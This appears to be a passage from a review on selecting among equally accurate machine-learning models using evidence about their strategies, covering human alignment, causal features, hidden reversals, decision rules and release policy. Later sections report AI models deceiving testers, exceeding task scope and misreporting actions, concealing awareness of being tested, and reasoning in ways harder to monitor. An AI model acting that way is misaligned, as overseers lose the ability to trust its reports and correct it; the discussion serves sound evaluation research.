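The two results are compatible because training with human maps gives a network information that the labels alone don't contain, while selecting for alignment can only pick from the networks that ordinary training has produced. Among the 84 ready-made networks, the more human-like ones were often less accurate. The experiments also measured accuracy on ImageNet itself, so they don't show that harmonised networks are more accurate on data from a new source.

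### Human similarity judgements

Another way to measure human-likeness is to compare which of three images people and models pick as the odd one out. A model's choice is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, found that models' agreement with people had a correlation of only 0.099 with their ImageNet accuracy.

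Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how human-like they are, which is necessary for choosing between them on that basis. The differences came mainly from the training data and objective. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives varied substantially in how often they agreed with people, while different architectures trained with the same objective agreed with people about equally often. Candidates that differ only in their random seeds share both data and objective, so they may vary much less.

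Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used such judgements for training. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. Adjust the representations of a large vision model to reproduce human odd-one-out choices. This "teacher" matched people on 61.7% of test triplets, where disagreement between people limits any model to about 66.7%.
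2. Have the teacher judge a large number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs.
3. Fine-tune other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

Ordinary vision models represent closely related things well but often miss broader categories. One model placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. After fine-tuning, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

The fine-tuned models also did better on new data. They improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test images show different subtypes of the same category. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also got better at learning new classes from one labelled example per class, in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

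AligNet is the best evidence that making a model more human-like can improve its accuracy under distribution shift. But each comparison was between a model and its own fine-tuned version. A developer choosing between two equally accurate models, neither fine-tuned in this way, needs to know whether the more human-like one does better on new data. It might not, even if AligNet works, because small differences between ordinary models may have nothing to do with the broad categories that AligNet adds.

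### Robust models that categorise differently

If robustness required a human-like strategy, robust models should categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four ImageNet classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagree. If the first classifier $f$ should see class $A$ and the second classifier $g$ should see class $B$, the search minimises

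$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the picture. The result might look like a lion to one classifier and a golden retriever to the other. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures in total, with ten people judging each picture.

On pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree and a person has to side with one of them, exactly one matches. The experiment shows that none of the four classifiers was clearly more human-like than the others.

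Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. On average, they matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other's 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore become more robust, at least to small deliberate changes, and still be only partly human-like in how it categorises pictures.

Rankings by human-likeness also depend on the test images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of people and models on distorted photographs. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers made the more human-like errors depended on whether the distortion was moderate or severe. A developer who ranks candidate models at one level of distortion could get the opposite order at another.

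### Predictors based on causes

There is a stronger theoretical reason to expect a model to be reliable on new data if it uses causes than if it solves the task as a human would. If smoking causes a disease, its effect on the body should be much the same in a new hospital, even if that hospital has more smokers. A statistical clue such as the patient's insurance company may be related to the disease differently there.

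The theory makes this precise. Let $X$ be the features and $Y$ the outcome. A model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $\ell$, and the parameters that describe the causal mechanism satisfy

$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all the datasets that could result from changing the features in any way, by any amount, without changing how they produce the outcome. The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error across these datasets. This guarantee requires the data to include every direct cause of the outcome.

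Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had data from several domains, such as different groups of people, so the researchers could train in some and test in another. They sorted the features by what other research says about their relationship to the outcome. For diabetes, the groups included:

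- causal features, such as education, sex and past smoking
- *arguably causal* features, which include all the causal ones and others whose influence is uncertain or runs both ways, such as obesity and diet
- *anti-causal* features, which the outcome itself affects, such as high blood pressure

They trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the original domains and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features came next. Models restricted to clearly causal features did worst, and in seven tasks they did little more than predict the most common answer.

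Causal models didn't lose less accuracy when moved to the new domain either. In seven tasks, the models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop. Models with only the clearly causal features had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the models predicted the most common answer. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had any, even though these features sometimes predicted extremely poorly there on their own.

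A small calculation shows how unstable features can still help. Suppose a causal feature and two other features are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently. A model that uses only the causal feature has 90% accuracy, while a majority vote of all three has 97.2%. In a new domain, the causal feature stays at 90% and each of the others falls to $q$. The accuracy of the vote is then

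$$1.8q - 0.8q^2$$

At $q = 0.8$, the vote's accuracy is 92.8%, so it still beats the causal model, although it has lost 4.4 points and the causal model has lost none. The causal model wins only if the accuracy of the other two features falls below 75%. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift between domains was strong.

### Objections to the causal test

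*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the experiment did not test the theory. Several causal features changed their relationship to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal features did not. Nastl and Hardt had not checked whether these relationships were stable before choosing the features, so the results may show only that the theory's assumptions failed.

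Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say their findings are consistent with the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. They compare this with a finding from education, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but much less so in California. The objection makes causes less useful as a guide for a developer, because checking whether a feature is stable requires labelled data from the new domain, and a developer with those data can test the candidate models directly.

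The researchers may also have misclassified some features, so they repeated the analysis with single features removed from the causal set or added to the arguably causal one, and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set in the new domain. The exception was a task about whether a pupil answers a question correctly, where accuracy improved when the skill the question tested was removed from the features. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the result, so this exception doesn't favour causal predictors. Special-purpose causal learning methods also failed to beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

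The results may not carry over to images or to larger shifts. Nastl and Hardt mention two medical tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods help, one of them predicting deaths after a hospital changes its computer system. They also suggest why the tasks they tested were different. If a new domain contains the same kinds of case in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind stays the same, so a model that is close to the best possible in the old domain will also be close to the best possible in the new one.

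The experiment's main limitation for choosing among equally accurate models is that the causal models were usually less accurate to begin with. For hospital mortality, they used only five of the 7,491 features. A developer who required models to fall within a strict accuracy margin would have excluded many of them. The experiment shows that giving up accuracy for a causal strategy is usually not worthwhile on such data. A causal strategy could still be the better choice when the models are equally accurate.

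### Expert approval and X-rays from other hospitals

There is less evidence on whether strategies that experts approve do better on new data. For the tree photographs, adding agreement with experts' masks to the selection score improved results by only a fraction of a point, and the test photographs came from the original source.

Training with masks looks more promising. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to learn which parts of each image are relevant, together with a classifier that learns to concentrate its attributions on those parts. On two collections of images from several sources, this method, ALIGN, was more accurate than six others, both on the sources used in training and on new ones. Masks from a general-purpose segmentation model were less useful because they sometimes marked the background instead of the object.

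The masks in this study came from a network, not from experts, so the study supports expert judgement only indirectly. Its mathematical argument also relies on the assumption that the relationship between the object and the right answer is the same in every source, which means that the sensible feature stays reliable.

Models that read chest X-rays are the best-known cases of unapproved strategies failing in practice. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on features unrelated to the disease. The models looked accurate on data from their original sources but failed at new hospitals. If most images of sick patients come from one hospital and most images of patients without the disease come from another, a network can do well by recognising the hospital.

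These failures show that a shortcut can be harmful, but not that an expert could have avoided it by choosing another candidate, because every network trained on such data may learn to recognise the hospital. Experts can also object only to features they can see. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, note that networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not yet been able to perceive.

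An expert might also reject a shortcut that would have kept working. Suppose hospitals everywhere use portable scanners mainly for patients too ill to stand. A model that recognises images from portable scanners could then be as accurate at a new hospital as at the old one, even though it isn't detecting signs of disease. Whether a shortcut keeps working depends on how the new hospital works, which a radiologist looking at heatmaps may not know.

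### Accuracy on the line

None of these standards can help much if equally accurate models perform about equally well on new data. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that this is often roughly true. Across many models, out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. In Gavrikov and Keuper's study, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on most of the other benchmarks averaged 0.79.

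The formal definition says that, for every model $f$ in the group,

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f))\big| \leq \epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where one percentage point matters more. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The number $a$ sets the slope of the line, and $\epsilon$ is the furthest any model may be from the line.

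If two models have the same ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies can differ by at most $2\epsilon/|a|$ on the stretched scale. Suppose $a$ is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and OOD accuracy is about 70%. A perfect choice between two equally accurate models could then gain at most about 3.5 percentage points. If $\epsilon$ is much smaller than 0.05, comparing strategies is a waste of time for anyone who cares only about average accuracy.

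But a high correlation doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon$. Salaudeen and colleagues trained chest X-ray models whose ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. If the models are scattered evenly around the line, those with the same ID accuracy still have about half the whole group's spread in OOD accuracy, since √(1 − 0.86²) is 0.51. If OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across all the models, two with the same ID accuracy will typically differ by five or six points. Differences in architecture and pretraining probably cause some of that spread, so retrained copies of one network might differ less.

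In other cases, models' scores on the original test set hardly predict their scores on new data. The 100 BERT runs scored nearly the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. HANS is an extreme test, because its designers chose sentences on which a particular shortcut fails. New data not selected this way will usually contain many examples on which the shortcut still works, and the more it contains, the closer the models' scores will be.

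### Reversals that averages hide

Accuracy on the line has led some researchers to conclude that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the average hides them. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a part of the new data where the relationship reverses:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the original data.
2. Record which of the new examples each model classifies correctly.
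3. Search for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.
4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

The search minimises

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\big(S - \|s\|_1\big)^2$$

Here $s$ gives each new example a weight between 0 and 1, $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is the models' accuracy on the weighted examples, and $S$ is the intended size of the subset. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

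The table gives the largest subset for which they report a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Examples | Reversed subset | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 1,800 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 710 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 944 |
| Objects in LabelMe photographs | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 4,200 |
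| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 944 |
| Animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 2,980 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 2,804 |

Several checks count against the possibility that the search algorithm found these reversals by chance. The reversals also appeared in models that weren't used in the search, though they were weaker when those models had different architectures. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the reversed subsets aren't just the hardest cases.

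On the 55,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. Certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were more common there than in the full set (68% against 61%). *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT LIDS, the university laboratory behind the work, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second.

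A relationship can reverse for most patients and still be positive overall. Suppose model X has an ID accuracy of 80% and model Y has 90%. For 77% of the patients in the new data, X gets 72% right and Y gets 70%. For the remaining 23%, X gets 50% right and Y gets 80%. Y leads overall by 72.3% to 66.9%, even though X is slightly more accurate for most patients. A correlation measures how consistent such a reversal is, but not how large, so even −0.60 could correspond to a small loss of accuracy.

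The reversals also depend on how the models learned the task. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which combine images and text, without training them on these datasets. On the selected subsets, their ID and OOD accuracies were still positively correlated, at 0.62 or higher. This could happen even if the models use shortcuts, because both sets of images may have been new to them or both may have been in their original training data.

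OODSelect shows that a model's average performance on new data can be a poor guide to how well it performs on a particular group. It doesn't show which of two equally accurate models a developer should choose, because it needs labels for the new data and finds groups where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with worse results, rather than groups where one strategy beats another at the same accuracy.

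That affects the reliability condition too. Suppose a shortcut is right for 90% of patients at both the old hospital and the new one, and the 10% it gets wrong are always those with an unusual form of the disease. A sensible model is also right for 90% at both hospitals, but its errors are spread evenly over all patients. Under the reliability condition, the sensible model has no advantage, because the shortcut is as reliable at the new hospital as it was at the old one. But among patients with the unusual form, the sensible model is right 90% of the time and the shortcut model is always wrong. The overall scores don't reveal this difference, but a few dozen labelled cases of the unusual form would be more than enough to show it.

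## Using strategy differences to approve or reject a model

A developer with several equally accurate models must decide which one to release, if any. Testing them on labelled cases from the new source would often settle the choice, but such cases aren't always available, and accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Some researchers therefore want evidence about a model's strategy to be a formal part of the decision.

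### Three proposals

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that if many models predict loan defaults equally well, a lender can choose among them for fairness, robustness or ease of explanation without giving up any accuracy. For example, it could prefer a model that relies on things applicants can change, so that a rejected applicant has a realistic way to succeed next time. Black and colleagues expect this choice to remain as models improve, because extra accuracy often comes from more complex models, whose predictions depend more on arbitrary details of training.

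The freedom to choose among equally accurate models also makes decisions harder to justify. A rejected applicant can ask why the lender didn't use one that would have approved the loan, and the lender can't answer by citing accuracy. Black and colleagues therefore want developers to write a *meta-rule*, a list of pass-or-fail criteria with a reason for each, and to consider only models that meet all of them. Their example for loans requires more than 95% accuracy, features that come only from the applicant's recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups.

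The criterion about banking activity concerns the model's strategy, and the other two concern its results. Black and colleagues warn against using a rule about strategy to get a result. Removing race from the inputs may leave racial disparities unchanged, because other features can produce the same predictions. If the aim is a small disparity, the meta-rule should limit the disparity itself. By the same reasoning, a hospital that wants a model to work elsewhere should require accuracy on another hospital's data, and use a requirement about heatmaps only if it can't get that data.

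Several models will usually pass. Black and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote, picking a model at random for each prediction, or picking one at random and keeping it. Voting suits governments because they have to be consistent. Keeping a random model suits lenders and employers, because a person whom one firm rejects may still succeed at another. None of these methods favours the more sensible strategy. If seven of ten candidates sort blocks by colour, for example, their majority vote will too. Any preference for the more sensible strategy therefore has to be in the meta-rule.

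Lee and colleagues go further and want interpretation to count as evidence of how well a model works. They set three standards. A claim about a model's internals should be *falsifiable*, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. It should be *reproducible*, so that it holds across runs and on inputs unlike the training data. And it should be *predictive*, which means stating in advance what the model will do under new conditions. They rate four families of methods:

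| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as a narrowed joint in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Sparse autoencoders get a low mark because of cases such as a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat data but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

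These ratings are judgements, and the one for attention seems too harsh, since attention heads helped predict which bracket models had learned nesting. Whether a method is predictive probably depends as much on the task and the models as on the method.

Requiring interpretations to make predictions also limits how far they can replace testing. Lee and colleagues accept that when two interpretations of a neuron fit the familiar data equally well, as "doctor" and "male" did, only their predictions about new inputs can distinguish them. Someone still has to run the model on those inputs, although the interpretations show which ones to try.

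In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that behavioural tests are probably good enough to measure what a model can do, but not whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. A model that is trying to deceive its testers can behave well during the test. Hubinger would therefore also have evaluators judge how well developers understand what kind of model they have trained and why training produced it. The more capable the model, the better they would need to understand it.

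Hubinger acknowledges that nobody knows how to measure such understanding. Evaluators could ask developers to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, as Li and colleagues did with brackets. But developers who predict well on ordinary inputs may not do so in the rare situations that matter most, and evaluators may be unable to recreate those situations.

### Four decision rules

The developer needs a rule for approving or rejecting models based on how their strategies compare. Suppose three models classify photographs of animals, and the developer has measured how much of each model's attribution falls on the animal.

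| Model | Test accuracy | Attribution on the animal |
|---|---|---|
| P | 91.0% | 40% |
| Q | 90.6% | 80% |
| R | 88.0% | 95% |

A *tie-breaker* uses explanations only to choose among models that are about equally accurate. With a margin of one percentage point, P and Q qualify, and the developer picks Q. This rule limits the loss of accuracy on familiar data to the chosen margin. However, it always selects a model, so if every candidate relied on the background, the developer would still release the one that seemed to rely on it least.

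A *weighted score* is a weighted sum of accuracy and explanation quality. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, as in the experiment on tree photographs, the scores are 0.808 for P, 0.885 for Q and 0.894 for R, so the developer picks R. One point of accuracy then counts as much as four points of attribution, a ratio that is hard to justify. Attribution also varies far more than accuracy in this example, so it determines the ranking despite its low weight.

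A *veto* rejects any model that fails a fixed requirement, such as having at least half of its attribution on the animal. P fails this requirement, so the developer picks Q, the more accurate of the other two. A veto can reject every candidate, which makes it suitable for features that a law forbids. A meta-rule is a list of vetoes.

A *trigger* leads to more testing. P's low score makes the developer suspect that it relies on the background, so they test it on animals in unusual places. If P does well, they release it, and otherwise they consider Q. The explanation can be less reliable under this rule than under the others, because a false alarm leads to extra testing rather than the rejection of a good model. But the developer must be able to find or create suitable test cases.

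### Rejection needs different evidence from approval

The choice between a veto and a trigger depends on how often the check flags sound models and how often it misses models that rely on a harmful shortcut. Suppose 20 of 100 models rely on such a shortcut and 80 are sound. The table compares two invented checks.

| | Broad check | Narrow check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut models flagged | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
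| Sound models flagged | 16 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Share of flagged models that are sound | 53% | 0% |
| Share of unflagged models with the shortcut | 9% | 18% |

If the developer used the broad check as a veto, it would reject 16 sound models to catch 14 bad ones. It works well as a trigger for further testing, because the developer can find 14 of the 20 bad models by testing 30 candidates instead of 100. The narrow check is safe to use as a veto, but passing it lowers the chance that a model has the shortcut only from 20% to 18%.

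Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes current tools as something like the narrow check. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". On this view, evidence about a model's internals can justify rejecting the model but not approving it.

Even rejecting a model requires confidence that the check rarely flags sound models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research with brain imaging before 2009. That year, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to relate to the people's emotions. The analysis had made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders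 and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends that researchers test each finding against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

A developer could apply this advice by testing a check on random networks, models known to be sound and models with a planted shortcut before using it to reject a model. The measured error rates may still be lower than in real use, because planted shortcuts are often easier to detect than real ones. In the study by Viviano and colleagues, attributions were a good guide to accuracy on artificial images but not on medical ones.

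### Banks, lenders and medical devices

Bank supervisors have long asked for more than accurate predictions. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk divided validation into a review of "conceptual soundness", ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. In the first part, reviewers check whether the model's design, assumptions and variables make sense for its purpose. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority included independent validation in its own principles, published in 2023. Comparing models' strategies could support a review of conceptual soundness, for example by showing that a credit model relies on a variable with no plausible link to default.

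Some banks are trying newer methods. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two Barclays analysts about using mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, to monitor AI. This is one bank's approach, not a regulatory requirement, and it concerns monitoring a model rather than choosing one.

US lending law comes closer to a rule for choosing among equally accurate models. As Black and colleagues described it in 2022, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, which in effect rules out models that use them as inputs. The official commentary also prohibited practices that had a disproportionate effect on a protected group if the lender could meet its business needs equally well in a way that had a less unequal effect. Black and colleagues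 argue that this puts pressure on lenders to look for the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models.

That comparison depends on who gets loans, not on how the models work. Lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. But the law Black and colleagues describe doesn't require lenders to justify their choice of model unless someone shows a disparate impact.

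In 2021, the US, Canadian and British regulators jointly published ten guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles include keeping test data independent of training data and showing that the device works under clinically relevant conditions. Testing a model on labelled cases from another hospital would help to meet that standard more directly than comparing heatmaps.

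### Release decisions at AI companies

The clearest recent rejection of a leading language model was based on its behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

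Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the authorised scope of a task and at reporting the actions it had taken, which were tested in two separate evaluations. The decision shows that a company will sometimes reject even a highly capable model because of how it carries out tasks. But OpenAI's stated reasons concern the model's behaviour in tests, and none required looking at its internals.

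In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but objects to a private company making it. A published meta-rule would leave the decision with the company but let outsiders check whether it had followed its own criteria.

Anthropic has used internal evidence in its safety assessments, and its interpretability team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

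This trend strengthens Hubinger's case for looking inside models. However, Anthropic's team says its tools for translating internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so a clean result from them can't justify approving a model the developer would otherwise have held back.

The tools can still work as a trigger. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. This doesn't directly reward true descriptions, but the descriptions become more informative during training.

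During the audit, the tool flagged cases where Claude appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers then checked these findings with independent methods, which is how a trigger for investigation should work. As in the model diffing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used the internal evidence to decide what to investigate.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has similarly moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks towards solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. For choosing among equally accurate models, the natural measure of progress is how much more accurate the chosen model is on new data.

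### How much a strategy score is worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose a developer has $k$ equally accurate candidates, scores each one's strategy and picks the highest scorer. The expected gain in OOD accuracy over a random choice is

$$\text{gain} = r\,\sigma\,m_k$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the strategy score and OOD accuracy across candidates, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their OOD accuracies, and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of $m_k$ is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The formula assumes that the scores and accuracies are jointly normal.

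These figures are illustrative, because no study has established typical values. With a correlation of 0.3, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and ten candidates, the gain is 0.3 × 5 × 1.54, or about 2.3 points. A perfect score would gain 7.7 points. Under the same assumptions, a score with a correlation of 0.3 would rank about 60% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

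Labelled examples can be put on the same scale. If the models' OOD accuracy is around $p$ and the developer tests each model on $n$ independently sampled examples, the correlation between measured and true accuracy is

$$r_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n}}$$

With $p$ at 80% and $\sigma$ at 5 points, it takes about six examples per model to reach a correlation of 0.3. The table gives the equivalent number of labels for other correlations.

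| Correlation with OOD accuracy | Gain from choosing the best of ten | Labels per model with the same correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 points | fewer than 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 points | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 points | 21 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 points | 61 |

Ying and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy. If that also held among equally accurate candidates, the score would be worth about 1.1 points, or slightly more than one label per model.

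Labels are usually even more useful than they appear in the table, because a developer can test every model on the same examples. Ten models need six labels in total instead of 60. Shared examples also make the comparison more precise, as they do on an ordinary test set. If the correlation between two models' errors is 0.5, about three shared examples give the same precision as six separate ones per model.

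The comparison with labels also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their standard deviation is 2 points, choosing by a strategy score with a correlation of 0.3 gains only 0.9 points, though matching it would take about 40 independent labels per model. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the same score gains 4.6 points, but two labels per model do at least as well. Strategy scores therefore compare best with labels when there is little to gain from choosing well.

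Developers can combine a strategy score with labels. If the two make independent errors, adding the score to six labels raises the expected gain from 2.3 points to about 3.1, while adding it to 50 labels raises the gain only from 5.1 to 5.3. The score is most useful when labels are impossible to get, because it then provides the entire expected gain of 2.3 points.

But in that situation, the developer can't measure the correlation on the new data and has to take it from earlier experiments. A correlation of 0.3 measured on 100 models has a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.47, which corresponds to a gain of 0.8 to 3.6 points. With ten models, the interval would run from −0.41 to 0.78, so the study couldn't show whether the correlation was positive or negative. The correlation may also change with the setting, as the link between attributions and correct findings changed for the chest X-rays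 from Hanoi.

The assumption of a normal distribution fails when candidates fall into separate groups, as many of the bracket models did. A developer choosing among such candidates can gain much more than the formula implies, but needs very few labels to do so.

### Selecting models that only look sensible

The formula treats the correlation as fixed, but critics can object that using a score to select models will change that correlation. Developers who keep choosing models by their explanations may end up with models whose explanations look sensible but whose strategies are no better.

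With the same correlation and standard deviation, picking the best of 1,000 candidates instead of the best of ten raises the expected gain from 2.3 points to 4.9. But the chosen model's score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, while its OOD accuracy will be only about one standard deviation above. Anyone who assumes the accuracy is as far above average as the score will greatly overestimate it.

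Selecting models by their explanations becomes harmful when the search improves the explanations but not the strategies. Black and colleagues warn that developers could do this deliberately, by searching for a model that avoids controversial features but makes the same troubling predictions. They cite other researchers' example of two credit-scoring models that agree on every applicant, although one model's explanations point to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. A reviewer would probably approve the second model, even though choosing it would not change the decision for any applicant in the data.

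Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models altered to deceive explanation methods. These models used race or gender for realistic inputs but a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create, so the explanations described a rule that the models never applied to real people.

A developer can also end up with a misleading explanation by accident. Suppose every retrained copy of a network learns the same shortcut, as happened with the 5 × 5 images, and the developer uses the broad check from the earlier example, which misses 30% of shortcut models. If the developer retrains until a copy passes and the check's errors are independent, the chance of approving a shortcut model within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

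Developers can respond by holding back some checks for a final test, just as they hold back test data. Suppose the copy that passes the first check must then face a second, which also misses 30% of shortcut models and whose errors are independent of the first's. If the developer stops when that copy fails the second check, the chance that a shortcut model gets through both within those five attempts falls to 25%. If the developer instead trains more copies after each failure, the second check becomes part of the selection. Each copy then has a 9% chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of 20 copies does so is 85%.

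The two checks must also fail for different reasons. A second attribution method may not help if the shortcut and the intended feature occupy the same pixels. It is safer to hold back a different kind of test, such as editing the suspected feature or measuring accuracy on a few labelled examples from the new source. A reviewer outside the development team could keep these examples so nobody can tune a model to them.

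The reviewer also needs to know how many candidates the developer tried. Black and colleagues ask developers to document the limits on their search, such as time, money and data, so that an auditor can judge whether they looked hard enough for a better model. If developers also recorded every failed attempt, the auditor could check whether they had kept searching until a model passed.
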